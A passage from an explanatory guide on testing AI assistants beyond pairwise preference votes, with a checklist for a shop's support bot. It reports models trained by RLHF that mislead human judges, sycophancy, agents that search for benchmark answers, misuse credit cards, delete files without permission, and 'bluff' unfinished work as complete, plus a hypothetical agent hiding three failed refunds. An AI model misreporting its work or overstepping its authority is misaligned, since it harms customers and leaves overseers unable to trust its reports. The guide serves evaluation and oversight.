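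For the stories, 35 people recruited online had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. They judged each output alone as correct or incorrect, rather than comparing two side by side. This measured an ability that side-by-side reviewers also need.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgments, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
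|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, people's ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the second row, people did worse than chance, even though they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made the mistake harder to find by reading the code.

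Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll raised the main challenge to the experiment after trying to build on it and finding problems in its code. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The program that gave the rewards received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to write answers that sound right, but it can't learn which answers are correct.

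Fluri and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was earning reward by misleading. They conclude that the missing text caused the original result in this setting, but their own follow-up makes that less certain. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something else they had changed must also have mattered.

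In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll didn't repeat the part of the original study with human judges, and retrained only the version with Arena votes. The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in the paper. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it, and that many companies also cut long texts in training.

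The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence that people can fail to notice when a model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate, because the human judges did have the full story and still accepted more wrong answers. The shop could create the same problem by fine-tuning its assistant on popular replies about deliveries without giving it the tracking data. The assistant could then learn to give reassuring delivery dates, but it would have no way to learn when a parcel will arrive.

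#### Checking the claims directly

In July 2026, Arena began offering a version of its leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account. A program picks out the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability counts as more factual. An answer without checkable claims gets no penalty, because declining to answer is better than stating something false. By default, factuality makes up 25% of a model's score and people's votes the other 75%.

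Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found that preference and factuality were only weakly related. Most of the models people liked best lost points when factuality counted for more. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of claims were true, and the average answer contained about five. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of being entirely correct (0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share of flawless answers is likely higher. The AI agents that check the claims can also make mistakes.

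The shop's team has to check the claims in replies against the shop's own policy page and order records, because a web search won't show whether parcel 4471 has left the warehouse. Preferably, the team checks a random sample that includes replies that won their comparisons.

### Effects that appear later

Some consequences of a reply appear only after a reviewer has read it. A customer who gets a soothing answer may write again three days later because the problem is still there. Another may stop checking the policy page because the assistant has always been right, and so miss its first mistake.

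Usage statistics can help, but the same number can be a good sign or a bad one. ChatGPT users returned more often to the version that OpenAI later withdrew. A customer who returns to a shop's support chat every day is probably angry. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* warns that live tests usually optimise for keeping users, which is easier to measure than whether those users are better off.

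*Too Good to Be Real?* examined a related gap between AI preference and real engagement. The paper uses "AI preference" to mean what language models write when told to aim for popularity, not what reviewers choose. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, ranked the answers to each question by votes, and then had models write answers for four levels of popularity.

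When the models aimed for more popular answers, they added more explicit reasoning. On the real sites, popular answers stood out more for emotion and memorable expression, and explicit reasoning was slightly less common in them. A program trained on the models' answers to predict popularity was also tested on real answers, where its predictions had almost no relation to the votes (rank correlation −0.07). Four model judges picked the most popular of four real answers only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

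When 100 people compared ordinary AI answers with real ones, they preferred the AI answers 60.4% of the time. This suggests that people's choices in a test can differ from the votes an answer would get on a website, but it isn't proof, because nobody posted the AI answers to count their votes. Votes also depend on who happens to see an answer, and they don't measure whether the advice worked. The study therefore did not measure delayed effects, and a team that cares about them has to wait and measure them.

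The shop can randomly assign customers to the two versions and count how many contact support again within 14 days. Detecting a rise in that share from 20% to 22% with 90% power takes about 8,700 customers per version. A smaller shop can have a few people use the assistant for real errands for a week and keep a diary of what annoyed them, but this will reveal only large or frequent faults.

Long conversations need their own test because a fault may appear only after several turns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 20-turn chats in 14 scenarios with two ChatGPT models, and two research assistants graded positive and negative behaviours at every turn. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model) two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. A shop that uses another company's model should repeat these tests regularly, even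 if its own prompt hasn't changed.

### Agents and the work behind the result

In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which extends blind comparison to finished professional work. People with experience in an occupation compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one a human professional made for the same assignment. This tests office work much better than asking the general public to vote on chat replies, because an accountant can open the spreadsheet and check whether the formulas make sense.

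But the accountant still judges only the finished file. Suppose the shop lets an agent issue refunds, and two versions both report, "All 40 refunds are complete." One version did issue all 40, but the other issued 37, couldn't find three accounts, and deleted those requests from the queue. An expert who compares only the reports will rate the two versions as tied.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The researchers read the logs with the help of language models and found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, or misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. A team can't tell from a collection of known incidents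 how common they are, but can use it as a list of behaviours to look for.

Arena doesn't use pairwise votes for its agent leaderboard, which it launched in 2026. It randomly assigns a model to each session and measures what happens, then estimates how much each model improves the results compared with a random choice. The first version combined five measures:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success
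- whether the user praised the work more than they complained
- whether the agent's fixes satisfied the user after a correction
- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

The first three measures still depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", which is then counted as a success.

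In October 2026, Arena began measuring such behaviour more directly with an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that newer generations do better, but that even leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have made checks they never made. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows that by late November the site had separate agent rankings for alignment, task outcome, steering and tool use.

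The shop can follow the method in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which a model judge reads the full record of a session and applies a rubric for one behaviour. The judge records whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. People should then read the severe cases, the close calls, and a few sessions that the judge passed. For refunds, a better check is to have a program compare the agent's report with the payment system. This would reveal the three missing refunds immediately.

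### A release checklist

The shop's team can use this list after a variant has won its confirmation round. The sample sizes are starting points for a small team.

| What reviewers can't see in a pair | Check before or during release | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claims are true | Check all claims in 100 random replies against the policy and order records | More false claims than the baseline makes |
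| Flattery, invented actions and other known faults | For each behaviour, run both versions on 30 messages written to provoke it | The new version does it clearly more often |
| Faults that build up over time | Have five people use it for a week, including long conversations | A fault that a second person can reproduce |
| What an agent did along the way | Read 50 full logs and compare the agent's report with the records | Any serious unauthorised action, or a false report of finished work |
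| Rare faults, or ones nobody thought of | Release to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, with the old version ready | Complaints or repeat contacts above a limit set in advance |

A staged rollout can catch faults that are too rare for the other checks. If the assistant does something terrible in one conversation out of 1,000, 200 test messages have only an 18% chance of including a case. After 3,000 live conversations, the chance is 95%. But somebody has to recognise the problem. OpenAI's small A/B test of the GPT-4o update was also a limited release, but none of its measures tracked sycophancy in enough detail, so it didn't stop the update. The shop should have someone read a random sample of conversations at each stage and not rely only on the complaint rate.

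The checks will sometimes contradict the win rate, so the team needs a rule before it sees any results. A confirmed serious fault should block the release no matter how much reviewers like the variant. An unexplained warning from an experienced tester should delay it for a fixed time, say three working days. If the team finds a fault in that time, it handles the fault like any other. If it finds nothing, it releases the variant to 1% of customers, and the tester reads some of their conversations. The team uses preferences only to choose between versions that have passed the other checks.

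Letting any single failed check block a release is risky. If five independent checks each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so in about 23% of harmless releases. The team should repeat a failed check on new messages before it blocks anything, unless the fault is so serious that a single case is enough. Blocking a release also leaves the old version in use. The shop's variant A still invented refund dates in 1% of replies, but the old prompt did so in 11%, so a rule against any invented date would have kept the worse prompt.

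The variant that falsely claims to have cancelled orders fails under this rule. Suppose it wins 64% of its comparisons but makes that claim in response to 9 of 30 test messages and 11 of 30 new ones, while the baseline never does. The team can connect the assistant to the order system or instruct it to say that it can't cancel orders. The second fix will probably lower the win rate, but the team should still release that version if it passes the other checks and is still worth having.
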